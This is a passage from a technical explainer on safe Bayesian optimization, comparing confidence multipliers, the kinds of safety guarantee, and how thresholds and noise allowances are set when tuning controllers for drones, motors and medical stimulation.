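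The length scale now determines how far from the tested gains a trial can be, as L did before. After the four trials at the seed, with β = 2, the rule certifies gains within about a fifth of a length scale. With a length scale of 0.20, this is 0.04 on either side, compared with 0.15 under the Lipschitz rule. With a length scale of 1.0, it would be 0.20, which is farther than L = 2 allows. Choosing too long a length scale can therefore cause a safety violation, just as choosing too small an L can.

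Dropping L also weakens the convergence theory. Berkenkamp and colleagues keep the safety proof but say it is difficult to prove that the algorithm explores everything it could safely reach. Their version also stops intersecting the confidence intervals, so a setting can leave the safe set after a bad measurement. Finding the expanders takes more computation because, for each candidate, the algorithm adds the candidate's upper bound to the data as if it had been measured, refits the GP and counts how many new settings it could then certify as safe.

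In the original paper, Sui and colleagues suggest a compromise that certifies a setting if it passes either test. They can still prove convergence, but the worst-case number of trials then depends on the total number of settings, not just the reachable ones. Fiedler and colleagues argue for keeping L because a known limit on the slope is extra knowledge the algorithm should use.

It is also possible to derive a slope limit from the RKHS norm bound B. Any function with a norm of at most B satisfies

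|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′))

*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) uses this kind of limit to define its safe set, so the user need not supply a separate constant. The limit can be much more conservative than a known L. In the running example, where s = 0.5, a function that reaches 1.0 must have a norm of at least 2. Even with B = 2 and a length scale of 0.20, a lower bound of 0.80 at the seed would certify only gains within 0.04 of the seed.

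### How large the multiplier must be

All these rules depend on bounds that are correct for every setting and every round at once. This is harder than getting a correct bound at one setting chosen in advance, because the algorithm uses earlier measurements, including their errors, to choose the next setting.

The formula in the 2015 SafeOpt paper comes from Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. Written as a number of standard deviations, it is

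β = √(2B + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ))

In this formula, B limits the square of the RKHS norm, and the noise must stay within a fixed range. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a much smaller value to be sufficient:

β = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here B limits the norm itself, and R limits how widely the noise spreads. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation R is allowed.

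In the 2017 formula, the term with R covers the effect of measurement noise on the predictions, and the term B covers the error that would remain without noise. After the first trial at the seed, for example, the GP's prediction at gain 0.40 was too low even though the measurement was exact, because the model pulls predictions towards zero where it has little data.

The quantity γₜ, which also appeared in the formula for t*, is the maximum information gain from t well-placed measurements:

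γₜ = the largest value of ½ ln det(I + τ⁻²K) over all choices of t settings

K is the matrix of kernel values among the chosen settings, and τ is the noise standard deviation. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) describes the information gain as a measure of how hard learning is under a given kernel. If distant settings behave independently, each trial reveals something new, so there is a lot to learn and the bounds can fail in many ways.

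In the running example, where s = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, one trial yields ½ ln(101) = 2.31 nats of information. A second trial at the same gain raises the total only to 2.65, because it mostly repeats the information from the first. If the second trial is 0.10 away, the total is 4.15 with a length scale of 0.20 and 4.61 with a length scale of 0.05. A shorter length scale widens the bounds by leaving more uncertainty between the trials and by raising γₜ, which increases the multiplier.

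Finding the exact maximum, γₜ, is computationally hard for long lists of settings, but Srinivas and colleagues show that repeatedly picking the most uncertain setting achieves at least 63% of it. They also show that γₜ grows no faster than about the square of ln t for the squared exponential kernel with one adjustable number. It can grow faster with rougher kernels or more adjustable numbers.

To compare the formulas, suppose that B = 1, R = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.01. The 2015 formula gives

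β = √(2 + 300 × 5 × 6.91³) ≈ 703

and the 2017 formula gives

β = 1 + √(2 × (5 + 1 + 4.61)) ≈ 5.6

The 2015 multiplier is about 125 times as large, mainly because of the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm. It also grows faster. At trial 100, with γ still at 5, the 2015 formula gives about 1,080, while the 2017 formula still gives 5.6 because it depends on t only through γ. If γ rises to 15 at trial 10, the 2015 multiplier is about 1,218 and the 2017 multiplier is about 7.4. With γ at 5, making the safety requirement stricter by cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the 2017 multiplier from 5.6 to only 6.1.

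Berkenkamp and colleagues state a version of the 2017 result that covers several safety functions and uses a larger constant, B + 4R√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)). For a single function and the same inputs, this formula gives about 14.

The table shows the running example with each of these multipliers, assuming the measurements at the seed average 0.85, the algorithm uses the Lipschitz rule with L = 2, and the multiplier stays fixed.

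| Source of the multiplier | β | GP's lower bound at the seed after one trial | Gains certified after one trial | Trials at the seed before the safe set grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common practice | 2 | 0.74 | 0.18 to 0.42 | 1 |
| Common practice | 3 | 0.69 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 1 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 5.6 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 1 |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | 14 | 0.14 | 0.30 only | 5 |
| Sui and colleagues, 2015 | 703 | −34 | 0.30 only | about 10,000 |

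The table gives only a sense of scale, since the 2017 theorem also requires the GP to assume a noise variance slightly above 1, far more than in this example. Still, the last row shows why nobody could tune a machine with the 2015 formula, which would keep the search safe by holding it at the seed for thousands of trials.

### Why users take shortcuts

The 2017 formula is much more practical, but it still requires a value for B, which engineers can rarely derive from what they know about a machine. It also uses the maximum information gain, which is calculated for the most informative trials possible, even if the actual trials provided much less information. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the safety result still holds if the user replaces this maximum with the information gained from the trials so far.

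Most users choose a constant instead. Fiedler and colleagues list published work with multipliers of 2, 3 and 4, and in 2024 they knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used the theoretical bounds. The first drone study used 2. Turchetta and colleagues used 3 and wrote that this choice "ensures safety in practice" and allows more efficient exploration than the theoretical value. In their tests on temperature sensor data, even Chowdhury and Gopalan set γ to 1 after cross-validation instead of computing it. Their algorithm had no safety constraint, so an interval that was too narrow could harm only performance.

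In a safe search, the multiplier determines which trials the algorithm may run, and a fixed value can lead to safety violations. Newer bounds computed from the data are often not much wider than those from the common constants, so users have less reason to guess. With a guessed multiplier, each step of the induction still follows from the one before, but no theorem gives the probability that the bounds are correct for every setting in every round.

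## What the probability in the guarantee refers to

Theorems that give a probability of safety differ in what that probability refers to. When a drone is being tuned, some methods described as "safe with high probability" guarantee only that each flight on its own will probably be safe, or that few of the flights will be unsafe. A drone owner who reads that phrase may expect a whole tuning session without a crash.

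### Five kinds of guarantee

A whole-run guarantee covers all the trials together. SafeOpt's guarantee, for example, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the run is unsafe, however long the run lasts.

A per-trial guarantee covers each trial separately. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) requires every trial to be safe with at least a user-chosen probability p. It uses this weaker requirement because stricter methods barely explore when there are hundreds of parameters to tune.

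A rate guarantee limits the share of trials that are unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) gives the example of a drug company that tests molecules on patients and wants few patients to have side effects. The paper's method keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below a chosen rate r without assuming anything about the safety function, but r has to be above zero.

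A cumulative guarantee limits the total size of the violations, which is the sum of all the shortfalls below the threshold.

The safety guarantee for the Lipschitz-only method of Fiedler and colleagues involves no probability. Every trial is safe if the function never changes faster than L and the noise never exceeds a stated limit. The user may still be wrong about either limit, and the theorem gives no probability for that.

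| Guarantee | Statement | What one unsafe trial in 50 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | P(f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t) ≥ 1 − δ | The run is one of the failures that δ allows |
| Per trial | P(f(xₜ) ≥ h) ≥ p, for each t | Nothing unusual if p is 0.99 |
| Rate | (number of unsafe trials) / T ≤ r | Permitted if r is 0.02 or more |
| Cumulative | expected sum of max(0, h − f(xₜ)) ≤ a limit | It depends on the size of the shortfall |
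| Certain | f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t, given the limits on slope and noise | At least one of the limits was wrong |

A per-trial guarantee limits the violation rate only on average. If each of 500 trials has a 1% risk and the trials are independent, the expected number of violations is five, but the chance of more than five is about 38%. A rate guarantee with r = 0.01 rules out a sixth violation. It doesn't restrict when the five permitted violations happen, so they could all come early in the run.

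### From one trial to a whole run

If each of 50 independent trials has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one violation is 39.5%, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605. A 99% guarantee per flight is therefore poor protection over a session of 50 flights if a single crash would destroy the drone.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. A run of 50 trials is therefore safe with probability at least 99% if the risks of the individual trials add up to no more than 1%, which allows 0.02% per trial when the risk is divided equally.

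The union bound does not require the trials to be independent. They rarely are, because they all run on the same machine and the algorithm chooses each one using the earlier data. With a 1% risk per trial, the chance of at least one violation in a run of 50 trials can be anywhere between 1% and 50%. It is 1% if every run with a violation has one in all 50 trials, and 50% if no run has more than one. Clusters are plausible in a safe search, because an algorithm that has wrongly certified a region as safe may return to it. SafeOpt's theorem also allows for clusters, since it limits how often a run contains a violation but not how many unsafe trials such a run contains.

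The same arithmetic applies when β is a constant, as most users choose. At the edge of a safe set defined by the GP's lower bound, the prediction is β standard deviations above the threshold. If the GP's probabilities are right, the risk of a trial there is the probability that a normal variable falls more than β standard deviations below its mean. The table assumes 50 independent trials, all at such an edge.

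| Multiplier β | Risk of one trial at the edge | Risk of at least one violation in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 68% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.5% |
| 3.54 | 0.02% | 1% |

These figures are pessimistic because many trials are well inside the safe set, where the risk is lower. They still show that a multiplier of 2 sets the safety level for each trial, not for the whole run. If the GP models the machine accurately, moving from 99% per trial to 99% for the whole run raises the multiplier only from 2.33 to 3.54.

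### What is random

In SafeOpt's theorem, a probability of 99% (δ = 0.01) refers to the randomness of the measurement noise. The machine's safety function is unknown but fixed, and Fiedler and colleagues stress that the probability concerns the process that generates the data. If an engineer repeated the entire tuning session 1,000 times on the same machine, with fresh noise each time, about 10 sessions at most would contain an unsafe trial. This is the frequentist reading, and the guarantee holds for every function that meets the theorem's assumptions. SafeOpt uses a GP, which is a Bayesian model, only to compute the bounds.

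In the Bayesian reading, the function is random too. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) assumes that the objective and the safety function are random draws from GPs with known kernels. The imagined repetition now involves tuning 1,000 different machines once each, where each machine has its own curve drawn from the GP. At most about 10 of them would have an unsafe trial.

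The difference matters to someone with one machine, because the Bayesian guarantee would still hold if 990 of the machines were safe in every session and the other 10 were unsafe in every session. Repeating the session or buying a better sensor would not help the owner of one of those 10, because the shape of the curve is what makes the machine's sessions unsafe.

Such a machine is possible in the running example. After four trials at the seed that average 0.85, with β = 2 and a length scale of 0.20, the GP's lower bound certifies gains up to about 0.34. Suppose that on one unusual machine the safety value drops from 0.85 at gain 0.30 to 0.45 at gain 0.33 and stays there. The readings at the seed would look the same as on any other machine, so the algorithm would certify 0.33 in nearly every session, although it is unsafe. Under the GP, the probability that the safety value is below the threshold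 at that gain is only about 0.4%, so machines like this barely affect the Bayesian guarantee.

The frequentist theorem covers the same machine only if its RKHS norm is at most B. A drop that steep requires a norm of at least 3.4. If the user has set B = 2, the machine violates the assumption and the guarantee does not apply. If the user has set B = 4, the multiplier is at least 4, the lower bound at 0.33 falls to about 0.34, and the algorithm does not certify that gain. The user therefore has to make a claim about this particular machine, whereas the Bayesian reading needs a claim about the population it came from. A manufacturer that tunes thousands of similar units may know the population well and care mostly about the share that fail, but a population average is less useful to a clinician with one patient.

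*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* calls the frequentist guarantees "worst-case" and the others "marginal", meaning averaged over possible functions. It describes worst-case guarantees as desirable when safety is paramount, but gives a marginal guarantee instead because worst-case ones depend on B. Marginal guarantees are also problematic because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the GP's intervals contain the true value with the stated probability only if the GP is the right model, which it generally isn't.

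The two readings also differ when there is no noise. The frequentist multiplier then shrinks to B and no longer depends on δ, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, SafeOpt's guarantee is certain for any function that satisfies the norm bound. In the Bayesian reading, the function's values between the tested settings are still random, so the guarantee remains probabilistic.

### How a Bayesian bound covers an endless run

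The Bayesian reading makes the multiplier easier to derive. Given the data so far, the value at any setting has a normal distribution with the GP's mean and standard deviation. The chance that it lies more than c standard deviations from the mean is at most exp(−c²/2). Srinivas and colleagues apply the union bound to all the settings and all the rounds, which gives

β = √(2 ln(|D| t² π² / (6δ)))

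where |D| is the number of settings on the grid. The factor t² lets a finite δ cover infinitely many rounds. Round t may use a share 6/(π²t²) of δ, and these shares add up to exactly one. With δ = 0.01, the first round may fail with probability 0.61% and the fiftieth with probability 0.00024%.

In the running example with 101 gains on the grid, the multiplier rises from 4.4 in the first round to 5.9 in the fiftieth. Amani and colleagues double |D| in the formula because their bounds must hold for two functions.

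These values are larger than the 3.54 in the table because the bounds hold at every setting, not only at the one the algorithm tries. The proof that the search finds a good setting needs this wider coverage. Under the Bayesian reading, the safety of a trial requires a bound only at the setting being tried, because the data already determine that setting and the GP directly gives the probability that it is unsafe.

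### A guarantee with two probabilities

The safety theorem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* is both Bayesian and per-trial. The method draws many artificial curves that fit the data and uses their highest and lowest values as bounds. The theorem then states that, at any round t, with confidence at least 1 − κ,

P(f(xₜ₊₁) ≥ h) ≥ 1 − ν

The confidence level 1 − κ accounts for the chance that the sample of artificial curves is unrepresentative. The probability 1 − ν concerns the unknown function, which the method assumes to come from the same distribution as those curves. The paper calls this distribution a modelling assumption and notes that it generally differs from the exact Bayesian posterior. The theorem covers all the safety constraints together, but only for the next trial.

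The experiments used κ = 0.001 and ν = 0.1. On hardware, the algorithm tuned two gains of a Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, for 20 iterations. The researchers observed no violations, although the chance of at least one would have been 88% if the 20 trials were independent and each had a 10% risk.

The actual risk was probably much lower than 10% if the model was right. The 10% covers the chance that the true curve for the reward or either constraint falls above or below its bounds at any of 10,201 settings. A trial is unsafe only if a lower bound is wrong at the one setting tried. The theorem doesn't quantify the difference.

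A user who wanted the guarantee to hold with 99% probability across all 20 trials could apply the union bound, which leaves a failure probability of 0.05% per trial for κ and ν together. The κ used in the experiments already exceeds that, so both would have to be smaller. The method would then need more artificial curves, which would generally widen the bounds and slow the search.

### The true value and the reading

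Sui and colleagues apply the safety limit to the true value, and Stenger and colleagues apply it to the noisy reading. The appropriate version depends on the source of the noise. If the noise comes from an inaccurate thermometer, a reading above the limit does no harm as long as the reactor itself is cool enough. But Stenger and colleagues also count random disturbances and varying starting conditions as noise. A gust of wind, for example, changes how a drone flies. In that case the true value f(x) is an average over many possible flights, and a setting with a safe average can still produce a crash.

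In the running example, protecting against such disturbances requires a margin above the threshold. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, keeping all 50 outcomes at or above 0.5 with probability 99% requires a margin of 3.54 × 0.05, or about 0.18, so the true value at every trial would have to be at least 0.68. On the side towards the gap, this requirement rules out gains above about 0.55, whereas SafeOpt's constraint allows gains up to 0.65. The margin does not include uncertainty about the curve itself.

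If the noise is normally distributed, no finite margin guarantees that a setting will satisfy the limit, because disturbances of any size are possible. For constrained optimization, Stenger and colleagues therefore require only that a setting satisfy the limit with a chosen probability. Their formula for safe optimization includes no such probability, so no setting could satisfy it with certainty under normal noise.

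Noise also makes it hard to check whether a run was safe. If the true value were 0.48, just below the safety threshold of 0.5, about a third of the readings would still look safe. The pendulum experiment, like most hardware tests, could show only that the measured values stayed within the limits. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee the rate with certainty only when the safety readings have no noise. With noisy readings, the algorithm cannot count its own violations exactly, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

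### The size of a violation

Whole-run and per-trial guarantees don't account for how far below the threshold a violation falls. Reducing δ makes violations rarer but doesn't limit how severe they are.

Wei and colleagues combine a per-trial guarantee with a bound on the total shortfall. Their method decides which settings to allow with the rule

μₜ₋₁(x) + zσₜ₋₁(x) ≥ h, where Φ(z) = 1 − p

If the required probability of safety p is 0.99, z is −2.33 and the rule uses a lower confidence bound, as other safe methods do. At p = 0.5, z is zero, and below 0.5 it is positive, so the rule then allows a setting if an optimistic estimate reaches the threshold. After the first trial in the running example, with a length scale of 0.20, the probability of being safe was 0.22 at gain 0.70 and 0.16 at gain 1.00. With p = 0.2, the rule would allow the unsafe gain of 0.70 and exclude the excellent gain of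 1.00.

The bound on the expected total shortfall after T trials is

E[V_T] ≤ (1 − p) √(C T b γ), with b = 2 ln(|D| T² π² / (6δ))

Here C = 8 / ln(1 + τ⁻²), as in SafeOpt's optimality guarantee, and γ is the maximum information gain. If γ grows slowly, the bound grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per trial eventually shrinks. A few large violations can produce the same total as many small ones, so the bound does not protect against a severe violation in a single trial.

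The bound is also too loose to be useful for a short run. For 50 trials with 101 gains, τ = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and γ = 15, it is about 94 at p = 0.5, and higher for smaller p. If no setting is more than 0.5 below the threshold, the total over 50 trials cannot exceed 25. Even with γ fixed at 15, the bound would not fall below the largest possible total, 0.5 per trial, until the run had more than 900 trials.

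Wei and colleagues set z = 2 in their experiments. By their formula, this guarantees only that each trial is safe with a probability of at least 2.3%. On random functions with 1,000 inputs, 81% of the method's samples were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for five other methods. But the safety threshold was −0.75, so if the functions had the usual variance of one, about 77% of all possible settings would have been safe.

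A further test suggests that the guarantee contributed little to the result. On a simulated hand with 55 muscles, Wei and colleagues varied z from 0 to 16 and found similar performance, although at 16 the guaranteed probability is practically zero. Much of the safety seems to have come from another part of the method, which searches only a region around the best safe setting found so far and shrinks that region after repeated failures. When they removed this restriction, safety got worse.

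They also used the method for a month on a paraplegic patient with an electrode array on the spinal cord. The algorithm recommended 441 of the 504 trials, choosing among patterns that already fitted clinical experience. Three of its recommendations were rated unsafe. They caused large leg movements but no pain or physical damage. The run therefore failed by the whole-run standard, although only 0.7% of the algorithm's recommendations were unsafe.

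## How a safety threshold is chosen in practice

All of these guarantees protect a machine or a patient only if values at or above the threshold h are harmless. The theory takes h as given, so the user has to decide what to measure during a trial, how to turn the measurements into one number, which values of that number count as safe, and how much margin to add.

### Which quantity to measure

If each trial records only whether damage occurred, for example whether the drone crashed, every safe setting returns the same value and the algorithm cannot identify the ones close to failure. The value also jumps at the edge of the unsafe region, while the GP and the Lipschitz constant both rely on gradual change.

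A useful safety quantity gets worse before harm occurs. In their later drone experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues limited the drone's angular velocity (how fast it rotates) because high values are a sign that it is oscillating around its target.

The quantity that the threshold applies to is a stand-in for harm and may not track it. In the 2015 spinal cord test, Sui and colleagues used the electrical activity of the rats' lower-limb muscles. Bad stimulation patterns set back rehabilitation and were often painful, so the algorithm had to choose patterns whose muscle response was above a threshold. But a response can also be too strong. The three patterns rated unsafe in the month-long patient study caused large leg movements, and a lower limit on muscle activity would probably have allowed them.

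### Performance thresholds and separate constraints

The original SafeOpt uses the objective itself as the safety function. This needs only one measurement and one model, and it works when dangerous settings also score badly. In the first drone study, the score penalized both tracking error and control effort, so overly aggressive gains scored lower because they produced strong commands.

Performance and safety often conflict because the fastest or most efficient way to do a task tends to leave little safety margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a robot whose shortest path runs close to an obstacle. Suppose the obstacle stands halfway along a straight 10 m path. A detour that clears it by about 0.5 m is 10.05 m long, one that clears it by 1 m is 10.20 m, and one that clears it by 2 m is 10.77 m. A performance threshold of "no longer than 10.5 m" would allow a collision and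 forbid the widest detour. Tightening the threshold would forbid more of the safe detours and still allow the collision.

The same conflict caused the drone crash described in the background section. The controller in that experiment had two adjustable numbers, a time constant that sets how quickly it tries to correct an error and a damping ratio that sets how strongly it restrains the motion. The search started from a time constant of 0.9 and a damping ratio of 0.8. A threshold on tracking error alone would have classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe, because a drone that reacts faster usually tracks better. Performance dropped abruptly at the crash, so earlier scores did not indicate that it was coming.

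Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore separate the two. Their problem is

maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ hᵢ for i = 1, …, q

where f measures performance and each of the q functions gᵢ measures one aspect of safety. After the researchers added a limit on angular velocity, the search stopped expanding before it reached the dangerous region. It tried higher damping ratios instead, which made slightly smaller time constants possible within the limit.

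Each separate constraint needs a measurement, a model and a seed that satisfies it, and a single tight constraint can hold up the whole search. The theoretical multiplier also grows, because each trial returns several measurements and the information gain γ includes them all. In the earlier comparison, the formula from Berkenkamp and colleagues gave a multiplier of about 14 for one function with γ = 5. With an objective and two constraints, γ could be as high as 15, which would raise the multiplier to about 19.

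### From a whole trial to one number

A trial produces a stream of readings. Each of the drone's five-second flights produced 350, and the safety function needs a single value. For an obstacle, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the smallest distance to it at any point along the path. For an upper limit, the safety value can be the limit minus the highest reading. With ω as the angular velocity in radians per second, their constraint was

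g(x) = 0.5 − max |ω|, with h = 0

A limit on average error can allow a short, dangerous episode. In another experiment, the drone flew a circle with a radius of 1 m, and its root-mean-square tracking error (the square root of the average squared error) had to stay within 0.2 m. Over 350 readings, the squared errors could therefore total at most 350 × 0.2² = 14 m². A drone that tracked perfectly for nine-tenths of the flight could be 0.63 m off course for the remaining half-second and still pass. The experiment also kept the limit on peak angular velocity, which some of these episodes could exceed.

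The most extreme reading catches such an episode but is more sensitive to noise. Suppose a drone stays at a constant distance from a wall, and each of the 350 distance readings has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The smallest reading will then be about 3 cm too low on average. Underestimating the distance is cautious, but it makes safe settings look worse than they are. The slope limit still holds, because if the distance at each moment of the trial changes by at most L per unit of gain, so does the smallest distance.

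A limit on a total suits harm that builds up over a trial, but it can miss a brief spike, as a limit on an average can. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tuned six gains of an electric motor drive. To protect the drive from excessive current, they limited the energy of the control signal, computed as the sum of its squared values.

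### Where the value of h comes from

The table compares the drone experiments with the rat data, the motor drive and a simulated mobile network. It gives upper limits in their original form.

| System | Safety quantity | Threshold | Origin | Seed | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 1 m move, simple controller | Tracking error and control effort in one score | 95% of starting performance | Share of baseline | Gains (−0.4, −0.4) | 30 |
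| Drone, 1 m move, nonlinear controller | Tracking score; peak angular velocity | 75% of starting performance; at most 0.5 rad/s | Share of baseline; engineering limit | Time constant 0.9, damping ratio 0.8 | Not stated |
| Drone, circle at 1 m/s | Tracking error; peak angular velocity | At most 0.2 m; at most 0.5 rad/s | Engineering limits | A controller that lagged behind its target | Not stated |
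| Rat spinal cord, recorded data | Muscle activity | Not stated | Level meant to exclude harmful patterns | Not stated | 300 per run |
| Electric motor drive | Control-signal energy; final speed error; performance score | At most 100,000; at most 2.5 rad/s; not stated for the score | Engineering limits | Controller supplied with the test platform | 5 runs of 100 |
| Mobile network, simulated | Number of users with adequate signal | 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Share of the range from worst to best | Random safe settings | 60 per run |

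A threshold set as a share of baseline performance is easy to choose because the user needs no absolute scale and the starting controller passes automatically. But it protects against settings that perform much worse than the starting one, and poor performance may have little to do with harm. The share also determines how far the search can move at first. In the running example, where the seed's value is 0.85, a share of 95% gives h = 0.81. Even if the seed's value were known exactly, the first step could certify only gains within 0.02 of the seed. A share of 75% gives h = 0.64 and would extend that distance to 0.11. The user also needs to measure the baseline carefully. If noise raised the measurement from 0.85 to 0.95, a 95% share would give h = 0.90, and the seed itself would count as unsafe.

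An engineering limit is more closely tied to harm, but the margin it leaves varies greatly. The motor's steady-state error, the difference between the speed it settles at and the target speed, had to stay within 2.5 radians per second. The starting controller's error was 0.067, which left nearly all of that margin. The drone's margin was much smaller, because Berkenkamp and colleagues report that it was hard to keep the peak angular velocity below 0.4 radians per second during the 1 m move. A limit of 0.5 therefore typically left less than 0.1.

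Some limits are set mainly to guide the search. Wang and colleagues treat the limit on signal energy as hard because crossing it could damage the motor drive. They treat the limits on steady-state error and performance as soft because crossing them only indicates a poor controller. Removing the performance threshold would eliminate the violations it causes, but the search would spend more trials on poor controllers. Readers need to know which kind of limit was crossed to interpret a violation count. Most of the 39 violations in their study were of soft limits.

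When safety is a matter of comfort or taste, the threshold can come from people's ratings. The film test in the 2015 paper used the average of all ratings, which is simple to compute but marks a film as unsafe even if the user rated it only slightly below average. A clinician might instead choose a level that a patient describes as painful, though patients differ and a patient's answer may change from day to day.

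*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* uses two thresholds in its mobile network. The first is for signal strength, and a user has acceptable coverage if the received signal is stronger than −130 dB. The safety value is the number of users with acceptable coverage, rescaled so that the worst antenna setting in each scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. The second threshold, h, applies to this safety value. The text describes it as the 50th percentile of users who must have coverage, but the parameter list gives h = 0.4.

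The same h can correspond to very different numbers of covered users on a rescaled axis. Suppose the worst setting covers 600 of 1,000 users and the best covers 950. A threshold of 0.4 then requires 740 covered users. In an area where the range runs from 200 to 900, it requires only 480. An operator that must serve a certain share of its customers would have to set the limit in users.

### What a higher threshold costs

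A cautious user may want to raise h. The table shows the effect of doing so in the running example with ε = 0.05, but only for the gains between the seed and the gap.

| Threshold h | Highest truly safe gain before the gap | Highest gain certified in the first step | Limit of the search | Reachable optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
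| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

Raising h from 0.5 to 0.6 shortens the first step from 0.15 to 0.10 and reduces the final reach by about 0.05. The search can still reach the peak at 0.40, so its result is no worse. At h = 0.8, the seed has no margin left after subtracting ε, so the search cannot take any steps. Many gains, including the peak, are still safe at that threshold, but the algorithm cannot certify them from this seed.

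Raising the threshold h from 0.5 to 0.6 also widens the gap of unsafe gains, from 0.65–0.75 to 0.59–0.80. At h = 0.5, a second seed at gain 0.80, where the true value is 0.60, could lead the search to the best gain of 1.00. At h = 0.6 that seed is still safe, but its true value equals the threshold, which leaves no margin for certifying any other gain as safe.

### Noise and false alarms

Many machines have an emergency stop that works independently of the optimizer. Wang and colleagues recommend one for safety-critical platforms because the optimizer's guarantee holds only with high probability. A stop that triggers whenever a reading falls below h can halt a trial at a setting that is actually safe. Stenger and colleagues point out that an aborted trial may return no performance value, so a false alarm can waste the trial as well as interrupt the session.

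Suppose the noise in the running example is either +0.1 or −0.1, with equal probability. The gain 0.62 has a true value of about 0.55, so it is safe at h = 0.5. Each reading there is about 0.65 or 0.45, and the lower one triggers the stop. Each trial therefore has a 50% chance of a false alarm, and three trials have an 87.5% chance of at least one. These chances are the same for every gain whose true value is at least 0.5 but less than 0.6.

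A search that certifies settings correctly will still run into these alarms. Let E = 0.1 be the noise allowance, the most by which a reading can differ from the true value. A reading y at setting x then certifies another setting x′ if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

The Lipschitz-only method certifies settings this way. The rule guarantees that the true value at x′ is at least h, but a reading there can be as low as h − E, which is 0.4.

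Doubling the allowance removes the alarm:

y − 2E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L|x − x′| on the way to x′. Therefore

f(x′) ≥ y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h + E

Even if noise then lowers the reading at x′ by E, it is still at least h. The two allowances cover the noise in the reading already taken and the noise in the next one.

Doubling the allowance shortens the search's reach, because each reading certifies E/L = 0.05 less on either side. If the seed's first reading is 0.95, the single allowance certifies gains up to 0.475 and the double allowance gains up to 0.425. If the search repeats trials until the noise happens to be +0.1, y − E equals the true value. The single allowance then lets the search approach 0.65, and the double allowance stops it at about 0.59. A single allowance with h = 0.6 gives the same limit as the double allowance, so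 a user who doubles the allowance and also raises h to avoid false alarms gives up reach twice for the same protection.

If a seed has little margin, the double allowance may leave no other gains that can be certified as safe. At gain 0.61, for example, the true value is about 0.57. With a high reading of 0.67, the single allowance would certify gains up to 0.036 away, while the double allowance would certify none. The drone's peak angular velocity had a similarly small margin. If its readings could be off by 0.1 radians per second, the allowance alone would have used up the whole margin below the limit.

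Another remedy is to leave the certification rule unchanged and trigger the emergency stop only when a reading falls below h − E, which is 0.4 here. Any such reading comes from a setting whose true value is below 0.5, so the stop never triggers on a safe setting, and the search can still reach as many settings as before. But the stop now misses more violations. A setting with a true value of 0.35 gives readings of 0.25 and 0.45, so a stop at 0.5 would always catch it, while a stop at 0.4 would miss it half the time. The lower stop is acceptable only if damage begins well below h.

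Both calculations depend on the noise never exceeding 0.1. Normally distributed noise has no such limit, so the user has to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms. Averaging repeated trials gives a better estimate of the true value but does not prevent false alarms if a single reading can trigger the stop.

### Effects that a trial is too short to show

Stenger and colleagues advise designing the trial to resemble the task the controller will perform. In their example of a cart that balances a pole, a trial lasts 30 seconds and includes three sudden changes in the cart's target position. A trial with only one change could be shorter, but it would test less of what the controller has to do.

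Some dangers grow too slowly for a short trial to reveal. Suppose a drone's oscillation starts at 1 cm and grows by 20% per second. After five seconds it is only about 2.5 cm, which most thresholds would allow, but after 30 seconds it is about 2.4 m. Raising h enough to rule out this oscillation after five seconds would also rule out a harmless, steady oscillation of 2.5 cm. The user needs a longer trial or a quantity that measures whether the oscillation is growing.

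When the slow process is well understood, the user can correct the threshold for it. Suppose a motor heats up with a time constant of ten minutes, so that after one minute it has completed about 9.5% of its total temperature rise. If the motor can tolerate a rise of 60 degrees in continuous use, the limit for a one-minute trial that starts cold should be about 5.7 degrees. A trial limit of 50 degrees, although below the continuous limit, would allow settings that eventually overheat the motor by hundreds of degrees. If trials are run back to back, each one starts with heat left over from the last, so the reading depends on earlier trials as well as the current setting.

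Conditions can also change after the tuning session. A robot's behaviour may depend on its battery level or the weather, and its actuators wear out. Berkenkamp and colleagues add measurable conditions, which they call contexts, as extra inputs to the GP, so the algorithm certifies settings only for the current conditions. Extra margin in h is the only protection against changes in unmeasured conditions.

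### How users obtain the seed

Engineers often have a working controller that can serve as the seed. The motor experiment started from the controller supplied with the test platform, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* suggests starting a real network from settings that operators already use.

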